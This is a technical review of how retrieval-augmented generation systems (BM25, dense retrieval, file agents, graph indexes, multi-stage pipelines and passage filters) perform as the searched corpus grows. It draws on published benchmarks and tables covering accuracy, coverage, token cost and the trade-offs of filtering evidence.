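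Wang, Xu and colleagues then replaced the agent's file tools with a BM25 search tool, keeping the same model and limit on calls. The table shows scores on the 150 questions. These scores differ from those above because they come from a separate round of judging.

| System | 1,144 documents | 511,959 documents | Tokens per question, full archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, single search | 81.3 | 54.8 | 5,800 |
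| File agent | 87.1 | 36.9 | 895,000 |
| Agent with BM25 | 90.1 | 69.4 | 101,000 |

With a ranked search, the same agent scored 32.5 points higher in the full archive and used about a ninth of the tokens. Its first search always used the original question, so it started with the same five chunks as the single search. Its 14.6-point gain over the single search came from its later steps, such as rewording the query or reading more of a document. The agent with BM25 still lost 20.7 points as the archive grew.

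Results for one file agent may not apply to another. Wang, Xu and colleagues also ran the same model on the smallest corpus with different harnesses (the software that runs an agent's tools and manages its steps). The model scored 86.3 with their harness and 43.9 with OpenAI's Codex.

### What a graph index costs to build

The graph systems have no scores for the full archive because Wang, Xu and colleagues stopped building the indexes for those systems. The table gives the largest completed index and an estimate for the full archive for each system that uses a large language model. Time is measured on a single running copy of the model.

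| System | Largest corpus completed | Tokens used to build it | Estimated tokens, full archive | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HippoRAG 2 | 131,876 documents | 724 million | 2.9 billion | 3 days |
| GraphRAG | 8,750 documents | 190 million | 7.9 billion | 50 days |
| LightRAG | 2,254 documents | 73 million | 102 billion | 4 years |

The estimates come from fitting a curve to the measured costs:

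cost = a × (corpus size)^b

An exponent b of 1 means that doubling the corpus doubles the number of tokens used. HippoRAG 2 (1.01) and GraphRAG (0.92) are close to that. LightRAG's exponent is 1.36 because it repeatedly rewrites entity descriptions as it merges new text into them, so a corpus ten times as large takes about 23 times as many tokens. The estimate for LightRAG is very rough because it extrapolates from measurements on small corpora by a factor of 200. With an exponent of 1.2, it would be about 42 billion tokens.

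By these figures, building HippoRAG 2's index for the full archive was feasible, at about three days. A stronger reason not to use it is that it scored 14 points lower than BM25 at 131,876 documents. GraphRAG and LightRAG scored lower than even dense retrieval in the smallest corpus, where building an index takes modest resources.

In ASTRA-QA, by contrast, most graph and tree methods beat basic RAG, but the comparison didn't include BM25. The questions also differ from those about the company archive, where a distractor may differ from the gold document only in a date or a decision. A graph that connects related entities can easily lead to both documents.

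Sometimes the graph contained the evidence but the system's own search missed it. Letting an agent explore the graph with several tools raised LightRAG's score in the smallest corpus from 48.6 to 70.8. The same approach raised HippoRAG 2's score there from 66.7 to 75.2, but the benefit had disappeared by 42,587 documents (54.8 without the agent and 54.2 with it). GraphRAG usually did worse with an agent.

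### Questions that need every document

BM25's overall lead depends on the mix of questions. At 42,587 documents, BM25 was ahead on average, but the file agent scored 56 on the completeness questions and BM25 scored 27. These questions ask for every relevant item, with the facts spread over groups of 4 to 10 documents. BM25's five chunks cannot cover a group of ten documents, while the agent can keep opening files. The agent also led on questions about a whole project, about contradictory documents, and about distant parts of one long document.

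There are only 20 completeness questions, so the margin of error for the 29-point gap could be as large as 29 points. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues also tested three systems on the full archive, with GPT-5.4 as the reader. On the completeness questions, their file agent found 59.0% of the gold documents, compared with 46.5% for BM25 and 33.4% for dense retrieval. However, it answered only seven of the 20 questions correctly, while the other two systems answered eight each.

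Wang, Xu and colleagues break down the scores by question type at only one corpus size. The crossover for abstract questions could come at a corpus much larger than 10 million tokens, or the file agent could fail on these questions too once it can no longer find a first document.

### Does the archive favour BM25?

Company documents are full of project names, product codes and acronyms. BM25 matches these exactly, but they may never have appeared in an embedding model's training data. Most of the questions use some of these terms. Wang, Xu and colleagues also used a small embedding model, with 0.6 billion parameters.

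Neither point fully explains BM25's lead over dense retrieval. Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues used a larger commercial embedding model, and BM25 still answered 68.8% of all questions correctly in the full archive, compared with 51.4% for dense retrieval. On the 125 questions written to avoid the documents' wording, BM25 answered 44.8% correctly and dense retrieval 32.8%.

The selection of traps may also introduce bias. For each question, the candidates were BM25's ten highest-ranked documents and ten more from a dense retriever, which usually searched only BM25's top 200. A language model then kept the candidates that were on the right subject but factually wrong. Wang, Xu and colleagues later ran the dense retriever on the whole archive for 90 of the questions. On average, only 1.2 of its top ten documents were among its original ten candidates.

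This cannot affect the comparison in the full archive, because every system searches all 511,959 documents there, regardless of which ones the experimenters labelled as traps. It could affect how steeply each score declines. Many of the documents that compete most closely with the correct ones in BM25's ranking are present from the start and lower its initial score, while many of those that compete most closely in the dense retriever's ranking are added later. This may partly explain the difference between a loss of 24 points and one of 28.

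Paraphrasing the questions narrowed BM25's lead over dense retrieval and widened the file agent's lead over BM25. BM25's lead fell from 16.6 to 12.1 points at 1,144 documents and from 15.7 to 10.2 at 2,254. The file agent's lead rose from 2.7 to 9.4 points at the smaller size and from 4.0 to 7.1 at the larger. These comparisons are approximate because the paraphrased questions are a sample of about 150.

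If users do not know the exact terms in the documents, the agent's advantage probably lasts beyond 10 million tokens. The paraphrase test covers only the two smallest of these sizes, and nobody has published the size at which that advantage would end.

### When a different pipeline takes the lead

Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, tested whether the best design for a small corpus is still the best for a large one. They used LASAGNA, their software for swapping individual parts of a RAG system. Parts that help individually may help less when combined. Based on separate measurements, the three largest retrieval improvements should have produced a combined gain of 47%, but the pipeline that used all three gained only 17%.

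The scaling test compared four complete pipelines. Speed uses a small embedding model, and Standard uses a larger one. Balanced also divides documents into a hierarchy of chunks, keeps more of them and merges related ones after the search. Max-Reliable is the most elaborate. The initial corpus of 5,132 documents combined medical abstracts, financial advice, scientific papers, debate arguments and Wikipedia articles. Levy and colleagues added documents from the same five collections until the corpus reached 200,000.

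The table shows nDCG@10, the measure of ranking quality used in earlier sections, for the two leading pipelines. The p-value is the chance of a gap at least this large if the pipelines were equally good, given how much the results varied between runs.

| Documents | Standard | Balanced | Runs | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,132 | 0.510 | 0.504 | 1 | – |
| 15,000 | 0.509 | 0.496 | 1 | – |
| 25,000 | 0.496 | 0.508 | 2 | 0.178 |
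| 50,000 | 0.481 | 0.505 | 3 | 0.039 |
| 100,000 | 0.450 | 0.471 | 3 | 0.327 |
| 200,000 | 0.432 | 0.491 | 3 | 0.003 |

The lead changes between 15,000 and 25,000 documents, but the gaps on either side are tiny and based on one or two runs. The systems differ more clearly in how fast they decline. For each tenfold increase in documents, Speed lost 0.115 and Standard lost 0.055. Balanced and Max-Reliable lost 0.015 and 0.019, which are not distinguishable from zero. Levy and colleagues suggest that Balanced and Max-Reliable declined less because they keep and merge more chunks.

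Every run used the same 93 questions, so the p-values do not account for variation from the choice of questions. That variation could give Standard's score of 0.432 a margin of error as large as 0.10, although comparing the two pipelines question by question would probably narrow it.

A second test used a different set of 43 to 56 questions on reading comprehension and combining several facts. Standard's nDCG fell from 0.860 to 0.789 as the corpus grew from 5,000 to 200,000 documents, and Balanced's fell from 0.840 to 0.757. Balanced was ahead only at 50,000 documents. So the best pipeline can depend on the questions as much as on the size of the corpus.

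### Faithful answers can still be incomplete

Levy and colleagues also scored the faithfulness of the answers in the second test. A judge model splits an answer into separate claims and checks each one against the retrieved text:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims in the answer

Faithfulness measures whether the retrieved passages support the answer, not whether the answer is complete or correct. An answer to the program-repair question that gave three of the 17 reference topics would have a topic recall of only 18%, but its faithfulness would be 100% if the retrieved passages supported all three. An answer that accurately repeated a distractor would also score 100% for faithfulness.

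The next table compares faithfulness with exact match, the share of answers that match a reference answer word for word, ignoring details such as punctuation.

| Documents | Standard: faithfulness | Standard: exact match | Balanced: faithfulness | Balanced: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.739 | 16.3% | 0.911 | 13.2% |
| 25,000 | 0.767 | 16.3% | 0.850 | 7.0% |
| 50,000 | 0.793 | 9.3% | 0.935 | 7.0% |
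| 100,000 | 0.774 | 9.3% | 0.835 | 7.0% |
| 200,000 | 0.793 | 9.3% | 0.838 | 7.0% |

Faithfulness fluctuated without steadily declining, while exact match fell by more than 40% in both pipelines. There were only 43 questions, though, so Standard's drop was from seven exact matches to four.

Levy and colleagues suggest that a larger corpus contains other documents that can support an answer when the gold document drops out of the results. They also mention that the model may give vaguer answers when the retrieved text is noisy, since vague claims are easier to support. They did not test these explanations.

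Standard's apparent rise in faithfulness may come from a change of prompt. At 100,000 documents, it scored 0.774 with a prompt that asked for supporting passages and 0.613 with one that asked for a single sentence. The table lists the higher score, but the 0.739 at 5,000 documents seems to come from the single-sentence prompt. If so, Standard's faithfulness fell from 0.739 to 0.613 with the same prompt.

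The added documents could also include some that answer the question but are counted as irrelevant in the retrieval scores. Levy and colleagues had a language model check 100 questions, each paired with an unlabelled document. It found no documents fully relevant and nine partly relevant. But a sample of 100 cannot rule out rare cases. If one document in 10,000 were relevant to a question, a corpus of 200,000 would contain 20.

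### Agents searching a million documents

Several studies have tested agents on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult questions whose clues are scattered across a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents. To enlarge the collection, experimenters add general web pages and keep the questions and gold documents the same. As in the company archive, agents that search raw files do badly. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), doubling the corpus to 200,000 documents raised one agent's average tool calls from 38.5 to 86.9 and lowered its accuracy by 13.6 points. At 400,000 documents, its accuracy was 37.5%.

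Zhuang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Retrieving Interaction Spaces for Agentic Search*, first use BM25 to copy promising documents into a workspace. The agent then searches and reads only those files, usually 7,600 to 10,400 by the end of a question. When the corpus grew from 100,000 to 1 million documents, accuracy rose from 77% to 81% with GPT-5.4-mini, from 75% to 83% with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, and from 64% to 65% with GPT-5.4-nano. When an agent using GPT-5.4-nano searched the raw files instead, accuracy fell from 71% to 60%.

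Adding irrelevant documents should not improve a system, and Zhuang and colleagues attach little importance to the gains. They suggest that the new documents changed BM25's word statistics in a helpful way, or that some of them were relevant but unlabelled.

A month later, *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) reported accuracy losses for every agent tested. Its method ranks documents with an embedding model and searches the files in that order, so matches from the highest-ranked documents appear first. One version also gives the agent some relevant paragraphs to start from, and another also reranks the matches. The table shows the percentage of 100 questions that each agent answered correctly with GPT-5.4-mini.

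| Agent | 100,000 documents | 1 million documents |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 workspace, tested by Zhuang and colleagues | 77 | 81 |
| BM25 workspace, in *A New Role for Relevance* | 77 | 69 |
| Files searched in order of relevance | 80 | 78 |
| The same, with starting paragraphs | 81 | 78 |
| The same, with reranked matches as well | 84 | 79 |

The first two rows describe the same system, yet their scores at 1 million documents differ by 12 points. Both studies added 900,000 documents from the same web collection, but *A New Role for Relevance* used long ones, which contain more accidental matches for any search term. The ranked lists still included 95% to 97% of the gold documents at either size, but the share that the agent's text searches hit fell sharply.

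Document length is a plausible explanation, but chance could account for much of the disagreement. With 100 questions, the margin of error for a gap between 81% and 69% is about 12 points, and the fall from 84% to 79% is five questions. The drop from 77% to 69% also compares runs by two different teams, because the 77% in the second row comes from Zhuang and colleagues.

Two other studies also found small or moderate losses when an agent had an index. In *Dr-DCI* (2026), the agent's accuracy fell from 80% to 70% as the corpus grew a hundredfold, to 10 million documents. In *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026), accuracy stayed between 70% and 74% from 100,000 to 800,000 documents. The agent with BM25 in the company archive lost more than 20 points as the corpus grew 450-fold. The documents added to that archive came from the same company, whereas most general web pages have little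 to do with the questions in BrowseComp-Plus.

Those questions have a single short answer, so an agent can stop once it has found and checked it. *MExAS* (2026) tests the harder task of finding every document that meets a description, which is closer to the completeness questions. Its full corpus has only about 10,000 documents, yet one agent's recall fell from 80% on a tenth of the corpus to 48.4% on all of it, and another's fell from 84.3% to 53.1%. Claude Opus 5.5's recall fell only from 84.2% to 81.2% as the corpus grew.

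*MExAS* also includes a system in which a cheaper model, GPT-6-Luna, reads every document in turn. Its performance should depend little on the size of the corpus, since it does not rely on search. But it wrongly included more documents than the agents did, and the amount it has to read grows in proportion to the corpus.

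## When a larger corpus improves answers

The nested company archive held every gold document from the start, so documents added later could push evidence out of the results but could hardly contribute any. Many real collections are incomplete, so a wider search can find evidence that a narrow one could not. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *Less LLM, More Documents*, using web pages and short factual questions.

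### Twelve shards of the web

Ning and colleagues randomly divided about 264 million English pages from ClueWeb22, a large web crawl, into 12 shards of about 22 million pages each. They searched one shard, then two, and so on up to all 12. At every size, the system retrieved ten documents, cut them into chunks, reranked the chunks and passed the best eight to the reader, which was one of five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows each model's F1 (word overlap with the reference answer) on 1,769 questions from Natural Questions.

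| Shards | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4 | 33.4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 29.9 | 38.9 | 44.2 | 45.6 | 47.0 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 41.0 | 46.0 | 46.9 | 48.9 |
| 5 | 33.3 | 41.5 | 46.5 | 48.4 | 49.5 |
| 12 | 35.6 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.7 | 50.4 |

The 4B reader gained 7.6 points, three quarters of them by the third shard. Some slowing is expected because the second shard doubles the corpus, while the twelfth adds only 9%. But each doubling also added less than the one before, with gains of 3.9 points from one shard to two, 2.2 from two to four, and 0.6 from four to eight. Beyond about five shards, the gain from any single extra shard was too small to distinguish from chance. The gain also depends on the questions. Over the whole range, the 4B reader gained 11.4 points on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but only 2.4 on WebQuestions, which come from Google's search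 suggestions.

A smaller reader with more documents can match a larger one. On Natural Questions, the 4B reader with two shards beat the 8B reader with one. The 1.7B reader needed three shards to beat the 4B reader with one, and the 0.6B reader needed six to catch the 1.7B reader with one. This is a generous definition of catching up, since a smaller reader only has to reach the larger one's score on either F1 or exact match. On WebQuestions, the 4B reader passed the 8B reader's F1 with three shards but never quite reached its exact-match score. These comparisons also limit the larger reader to one shard. When both have all 12, the 14B reader still leads the 4B reader by 2.5 points on Natural Questions.

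Searching more documents appears to add very little computation compared with running a larger model. Ning and colleagues estimate that searching one shard takes about 7 million arithmetic operations per question, while writing the answer takes 1.7 trillion even with the smallest reader. Their estimate excludes building the index and keeping it in memory. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026), a review of such trade-offs, argues that a larger datastore saves money overall only if the savings exceed the costs of indexing, storage, serving and updates.

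### Coverage and utilisation

A larger corpus could raise scores by putting the answer in the prompt more often, or by helping the reader make better use of what it receives. Ning and colleagues separate the two with these measures:

coverage = share of questions for which at least one of the eight chunks contains a correct answer string

success rate = share of the questions missed without retrieval that the reader answers correctly with it

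utilisation ratio = success rate / coverage

Unlike the faithfulness scores of Levy and colleagues, the utilisation ratio gives credit only for correct answers.

Suppose a reader can answer 200 of 1,000 questions without retrieval. With one shard, the retrieved chunks contain the answers to 500 of the 1,000 questions, so coverage is 50%. The reader now answers 160 of the 800 questions it had missed, or 20%. Dividing this success rate by coverage gives a utilisation ratio of 40%. With more shards, coverage rises to 60% and the reader answers 192 of the 800, or 24%. The ratio is still 40%, so better coverage accounts for the 32 extra answers. If the reader had still answered only 160, the ratio would have fallen to 33%, perhaps because distractors came with the new evidence.

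In the experiment, coverage generally rose with the corpus while the utilisation ratio stayed roughly constant for each reader. The ratio peaked near 42% for the 1.7B and 4B readers and was lower for the 14B reader. This doesn't necessarily mean the largest model is worse at using evidence, since the questions it cannot answer from memory are probably harder. Most of the benefit came from the first shard, which let the readers answer 16% to 21% of the questions they had missed without retrieval. The second shard added only 3 to 4 percentage points.

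The ratio is an imperfect measure of how well a reader uses evidence. Coverage includes all questions, but the success rate includes only those the reader missed without retrieval. In the example, the 500 covered questions might include 180 of the 200 that the reader already knew. Only 320 of the other 800 would then be covered, and the reader would be using half of its opportunities, not 40%. The success rate also ignores answers that retrieval turns from right to wrong, although F1 includes those questions and still rose.

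A passage that contains the answer string may not support the answer. For example, one question is about which soft drink used the slogan "Obey your thirst". A list of Coca-Cola's brands contains the answer, "Sprite", but not the slogan. A larger corpus contains more of these accidental matches, especially when the answer is a year or a common name. If accidental matches had accounted for a growing share of coverage as the corpus grew, the utilisation ratio should have fallen, unless better passages for other questions offset the effect.

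*Recall Is Not Enough* (2026) also found a higher mean F1 when the prompt contained a correct answer (0.596) than when it did not (0.123), although easy questions may account for part of that gap. Coverage has to be measured in the final prompt rather than the search results, because 27% of questions with perfect retrieval lost the answer when the system trimmed the passages to fit its limit.

### Trillion-token datastores and smaller ones

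Before Ning and colleagues, *The Web Is Your Oyster* (2021) also found gains from a wider corpus. It replaced Wikipedia with a far larger collection of web pages and matched or beat Wikipedia-based systems on several tasks. Dense retrieval beat BM25 on Wikipedia but not on the web pages.

In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) extended the search to 1.4 trillion tokens of web pages, books, research papers, code and other text. They drew random samples from this collection to simulate smaller datastores. As the datastore grew, scores rose steadily on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. Scores also rose on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, but results on medical exam questions (MedQA) were mixed.

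They also compared the full datastore with single sources. The table shows scores for Llama 2 (7 billion parameters), which received three passages per question.

| Questions | No retrieval | Wikipedia only | Full datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.1 | 72.6 | 77.0 |
| Natural Questions | 26.6 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| MMLU | 45.8 | 48.3 | 49.3 |
| MedQA | 36.6 | 38.5 | 39.4 |

Expanding the datastore from Wikipedia to several hundred times as much text did not change the score on Natural Questions. The annotators had taken the answers from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which Shao and colleagues call exactly the right datastore for this task. The score did rise when the datastore was a random sample and the sample grew. A 10% sample contains only about 10% of Wikipedia, so enlarging it restores missing evidence, while adding other text to the whole of Wikipedia does not.

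The score did not fall either, perhaps because web pages repeat so much of Wikipedia that they can often replace a passage pushed out of the results. The search also ranked some useful evidence too low. When Shao and colleagues reordered the first 500 results with a method that used the correct answer, the scores were well above those from an ordinary reranker.

A small, well-chosen corpus can do about as well as a much larger one. Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, built a datastore of 380 billion words. They filtered its general web text from 894 billion words to 172 billion and added educational material. With Llama 3.1 8B as the reader, this datastore averaged about 76% over four groups of MMLU subjects, compared with about 75% for a larger, trillion-token datastore, and needed 4% of the memory. The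 larger datastore did better in the humanities. The two also differ in content and search method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of size.

Lyu and colleagues also tested each source separately, using the same approximate search and three passages. On competition mathematics, mathematical texts alone scored 52.7 and the full datastore scored 50.3. Averaged over all the tests, the full datastore scored slightly higher, 52.2 to 51.6. Widening a collection that already covers one kind of question well can therefore lower scores on those questions, even if it improves the average across many kinds. A more precise search raised the full datastore's mathematics score to 55.1, but Lyu and colleagues did not report results for that search on the mathematical texts alone.

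Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, found that gains can shrink early as the datastore grows. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters and tested them with nested datastores. A datastore with one token per model parameter already provided a median of 91% of the largest gain they observed. This ratio cannot be a general rule for choosing a corpus size. For a 4B reader it would mean 4 billion tokens. The first ClueWeb22 shard almost certainly exceeds that, yet F1 still rose by 7.6 points after the first shard. Singh and colleagues measured the gain by the probability that a model gave to the correct answer, not by F1.

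A larger datastore can also help without supplying new information. In the same study, the larger models kept 72% to 92% of the gain when the datastore contained only text from their own training data. *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier* (2025) also reports a benefit from retrieving training text. Qwen3 may have been trained on many of the pages in ClueWeb22, and Ning and colleagues caution against extending their results to company archives, which are mostly absent from a model's training data.

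### New evidence and displaced evidence

With a fixed number of passages, widening the search increases the evidence that reaches the reader if

new evidence retrieved > old evidence displaced

Evidence here means facts or topics, not passages. Losing a passage costs nothing if another one in the prompt makes the same point.

Each random web shard can add both pages that answer previously unanswerable questions and distractors that push out useful pages. The rise in F1 is the net effect of both, so it does not show that the distractors were harmless. Gains shrink as new shards increasingly repeat answers the search has already found.

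ASTRA-QA scores answers against fixed references, so an answer gets no credit for topics that the designated sources lack. In the company archive, little evidence should remain outside the smallest corpus, because Wang, Xu and colleagues used labels that already drew on candidates from BM25, dense retrieval and a file agent. Both designs keep the left side of the inequality close to zero and measure the right side, so the losses in these tests do not contradict the gains from web shards.

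Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026), in *GPBam*, provide figures from which both sides can be estimated for long answers. Their benchmark has 81 practice exam cases in German public law. Each answer is a legal opinion, and the reference solutions average about 7,000 words and 52 cited provisions. The first corpus contains 106,354 provisions of federal law but no state law, which accounts for 39% of the cited provisions. Adding 7,008 articles of Bavarian law makes the corpus only 7% larger but supplies most of the missing provisions. The counts in the last two rows of the table follow from the published percentages.

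| | Federal law | Federal and Bavarian law |
|---|---|---|
| Cited provisions present in the corpus | 54.2% | 91.3% |
| Cited provisions in the top ten results | 2.28% | 3.50% |
| State provisions found, all cases | 0 | about 70 |
| Other provisions found, all cases | about 96 | about 77 |

The wider search gained about 70 relevant provisions and displaced about 19. The condition holds, but the net gain is only 0.6 provisions per case, which raised the number each opinion could draw on from about 1.2 to 1.8 of its 52. Across five readers, the essay scores changed by between −0.8 and +1.8 points out of 100, which could easily be chance. The essays and the retrieval figures also seem to come from slightly different ways of merging search results, so they match only approximately.

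Even a perfect search would have had a limited effect. When Zubaer and colleagues supplied the full text of 91% of the cited provisions, seven readers scored only 2 to 6 points higher than with no retrieval. The instructions also differed between the two conditions. Still, the writer of a legal opinion must spot the issues and apply the law to the facts, even when given the text of the statute.

### An abstract question with complete and incomplete sources

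As an example of an abstract question, Wang and colleagues ask how GraphRAG and LightRAG differ and what the strengths and limitations of each are. A search of only the two papers that introduced these methods should fully cover how the designs differ, but not their limitations. For instance, Zeng and colleagues later showed that LightRAG's lead over ordinary RAG disappeared under fairer judging.

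The next table uses invented numbers to show what might happen when the search widens to hundreds of papers on retrieval. For simplicity, it leaves out the strengths.

| Part of the answer | Topics in a full answer | Retrieved from the two papers | New | Displaced | Retrieved from the wide corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design differences | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Limitations | 8 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 6 |

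A larger corpus can only hurt the part with complete sources, but it helps the part with incomplete sources. Overall, the evidence reaching the reader covers 12 of the 18 topics instead of 11, which raises potential recall from 61% to 67%.

The same retrieved passages would give the opposite result if the reference answer were drawn only from the two original papers. If those papers mention just three of the limitations, the reference has 13 topics. The evidence would then cover 11 of them (85%) in the narrow search and eight (62%) in the wide one.

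Sources can also become incomplete over time. *OpenScholar* (2024), which presents a system for answering questions from scientific literature, compares an older collection of papers with a newer one. With the newer collection, the same retriever returned many papers from 2023 and 2024 in its top 20 results. This finding doesn't show whether the answers improved or how much useful older material the new papers displaced.

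### How far the factual results carry over

Ning and colleagues' system retrieves eight chunks per question, so 17 factual questions would receive 136 chunks in total, while one abstract question covering 17 topics would receive eight. A ten-point rise in factual coverage is therefore a poor predictor of how much topic recall will rise.

Dense retrieval tends to favour documents with similar facts, as *Search for Coverage* (2026) also describes. This is a bigger problem for abstract questions than for factual ones. A tenth page about the attention mechanism might displace the only passage on a rarer topic in the program-repair question, but it would be harmless or even useful for a factual question about attention.

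The constant utilisation ratio is no safer to extrapolate. Shao and colleagues left long answers to future work, and Ning and colleagues tested only short ones. When Qing and colleagues tested long answers, similar but irrelevant conversations lowered scores even though the prompt always contained all the necessary evidence. A reader model can therefore use evidence less well as a wider search brings in more distractors, even when coverage improves.

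The distinction between coverage and utilisation carries over to abstract questions, with topics in place of answer strings. Diminishing returns probably carry over too, but they may set in later. A few million pages can be enough to find one popular fact, while the rarest of 17 topics may appear in only a handful of documents.

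## Ways to narrow the search and what they cost

A system can keep a large corpus available but limit what it searches, or what it passes to the model, for each question. It can choose documents before searching their passages, discard some of the passages it retrieves, or extract the same few facts from every document into a table and query the table. All three methods can remove evidence along with the distractors, and more evidence can be lost when the question is abstract.

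### What a filter can afford to discard

Suppose a filter keeps 90% of supporting passages and removes 80% of distractors. This is a good trade for a question that needs only one passage. But if a question needs ten passages and the filter judges each one independently, the chance of keeping all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The table shows how this chance depends on the filter.

| Passages needed | Filter keeps 90% of evidence | 95% | 99% |
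|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 4 | 66% | 81% | 96% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% | 90% |
| 17 | 17% | 42% | 84% |

The filter that keeps 90% of relevant documents would make about 65% of counts over ten documents wrong. A summary with one topic per passage would lose only one topic in ten on average.

The losses may also come in groups. If all ten passages are in one paper and the filter accepts or rejects whole papers, the reader gets all ten passages 90% of the time and none 10% of the time. Using filters in sequence increases the losses. If the ten passages come from ten documents, and a document filter and a passage filter each keep 90%, all ten survive only 12% of the time.

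Abstract questions need filters that seldom discard evidence, even if they let more distractors through, because a distractor does harm only if it misleads the reader, whereas a discarded passage is certain to be missing. A filter that keeps 98% of the evidence and removes only half of the distractors would keep all ten evidence passages 82% of the time.

The filter's effect also depends on what the reader would have received without it. Suppose a search returns ten supporting passages and 30 distractors, and the filter keeps nine of the supporting passages and six of the distractors. If the prompt has room for all 40 candidates, the reader loses one supporting passage to the filter. But if the prompt has room for only 15, and the top 15 candidates include six supporting passages, the filter increases the number of supporting passages from six to nine.

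### Choosing documents before passages

This method uses the question and a short description of each document to choose a small set of documents to search. It aims to avoid retrieving a plausible passage from the wrong document. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, for questions about non-disclosure agreements, more than 95% of the chunks retrieved from a pool of 362 documents came from the wrong one. These agreements are nearly identical apart from details such as names and dates, which most chunks do not repeat.

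Reuter and colleagues keep every document in the search. A language model summarises each document in about 150 characters, and the system adds this summary to the start of each of the document's 500-character chunks before indexing. This roughly halved the share of retrieved chunks that came from the wrong document. The same approach might help basic RAG with ASTRA-QA's single-paper summaries, but the study tested only retrieval, not answers.

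The added summary can also outweigh the chunk's own content. One question was whether an agreement with the company Evelozcity let the recipient independently develop similar information. The search found the right clause with a generic summary, but with a more detailed one that followed legal experts' guidance, it returned the right agreement's opening boilerplate instead.

The system in *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* (Choe, Kim and Jung, 2025) excludes all but five of the 145,897 company filings in its corpus before it searches for passages. It chooses the five by comparing the question with a summary of each filing's cover page, which gives the company, the type of report and the period. Answer accuracy was 42.4%, compared with 32.8% when an ordinary dense search replaced this selection step. The two versions also used different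 embedding models, so the selection step may not explain the whole gap.

A mistake in choosing documents is hard to undo. In *Retriever-Free Retrieval* (2026), a model first accepts or rejects each document, and the system never examines passages in the rejected ones. *A Cybersecurity MLPS Large Language Model with Multi-Path Retrieval Fusion* (2026), which describes a similar method for security regulations, notes that later steps can do little to correct a wrong choice of documents. The system of Choe and colleagues has a partial safeguard. If a question compares Adobe's income in two years and the search finds the figure for only one, a language model detects the gap and writes a new query for the other. This works when the question makes clear what information is needed. The program-repair question names two families of methods but none of the 17 topics, so a model could not easily detect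 that the copy mechanism was missing.

In *PluriHopRAG*, Sveistrys and Kunert (2025) designed a document filter for questions that require checking every document, such as which turbine in a wind park has the most reports of gearbox wear. They wrote 48 questions about 191 technical reports from the wind industry. A language model breaks each question into smaller questions to ask of a single report and writes a summary of what a relevant report might contain. The system retrieves chunks from every report, and a reranker compares them with the summary. The system drops reports that score below 0.1. A language model then answers the smaller questions for each remaining report, and a final step combines the answers.

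Measured against human labels, the filter removed almost 50% of the irrelevant reports and 10% of the relevant ones. If 20 of the 191 reports were relevant to a question, the filter would keep about 18 of them and about 86 irrelevant ones, so the model would still have to read more than half of the collection. A low threshold makes sense here because the model reads each report separately, so an irrelevant report costs money but does not displace a relevant one. If the filter's errors were independent, it would keep all 20 relevant reports only 12% of the time.

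The full system covered more of the statements in the reference answers than standard RAG did. With Claude 4 Sonnet, recall rose from 43% to 57%, and precision stayed at 47%. With GPT-4o, recall rose from 26% to 39%, but precision fell from 64% to 48%. Sveistrys and Kunert did not test the system without the filter, so the improvement may come mostly from querying each report separately.

### Judging passages after the search

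A passage filter selects the retrieved candidates that seem useful for the question and passes them on. *A Single Pass Captures the Gain of Document Assessment in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares several ways of assessing candidates, using the same candidates, reader and prompt length for each. In the simplest, a language model rates each document's relevance from 0 to 5, and the reader receives the five highest-rated documents. A version that takes more computation averages three ratings of each document's general quality.

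The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The first three rows are simple averages over five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, and the last two are for Mistral-7B alone.

| Questions | No judging | One relevance rating | Three quality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting web pages | 65.4 | 68.7 | 68.2 |
| People or things that share a name | 17.3 | 18.4 | 18.0 |
| Natural Questions | 34.5 | 37.2 | 38.3 |
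| TriviaQA, random distractors | 71.4 | 78.2 | 76.8 |
| TriviaQA, misleading distractors | 41.6 | 47.8 | 51.0 |

One relevance rating gave most of the gain. Repeating the rating added almost nothing, because the repeated ratings mostly selected the same documents. Rating helped more when the prompt had room for fewer documents. On the conflicting web pages, Llama 3.1 70B gained 11.4 points with room for three documents but only 2.1 with room for ten. Nearly every set of candidates fitted into ten places, so the ratings could usually change only the order.

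The TriviaQA rows come from a controlled test that mixed up to five passages of evidence with five distractors, which were either evidence for other questions or generated passages arguing for a plausible wrong answer. Filtering by relevance rating improved accuracy by similar amounts with both kinds of distractor (6.8 and 6.2 points), but accuracy with the misleading passages was about 30 points lower both before and after filtering. A passage that argues for a wrong answer is still relevant to the question, so a relevance rating is a weak defence against it. Reranking has a similar limit, because the irrelevant passages it ranks highly tend to be especially distracting. With a single quality rating, accuracy reached 51.4% on the misleading distractors, though the lead over the relevance rating could be due to chance.

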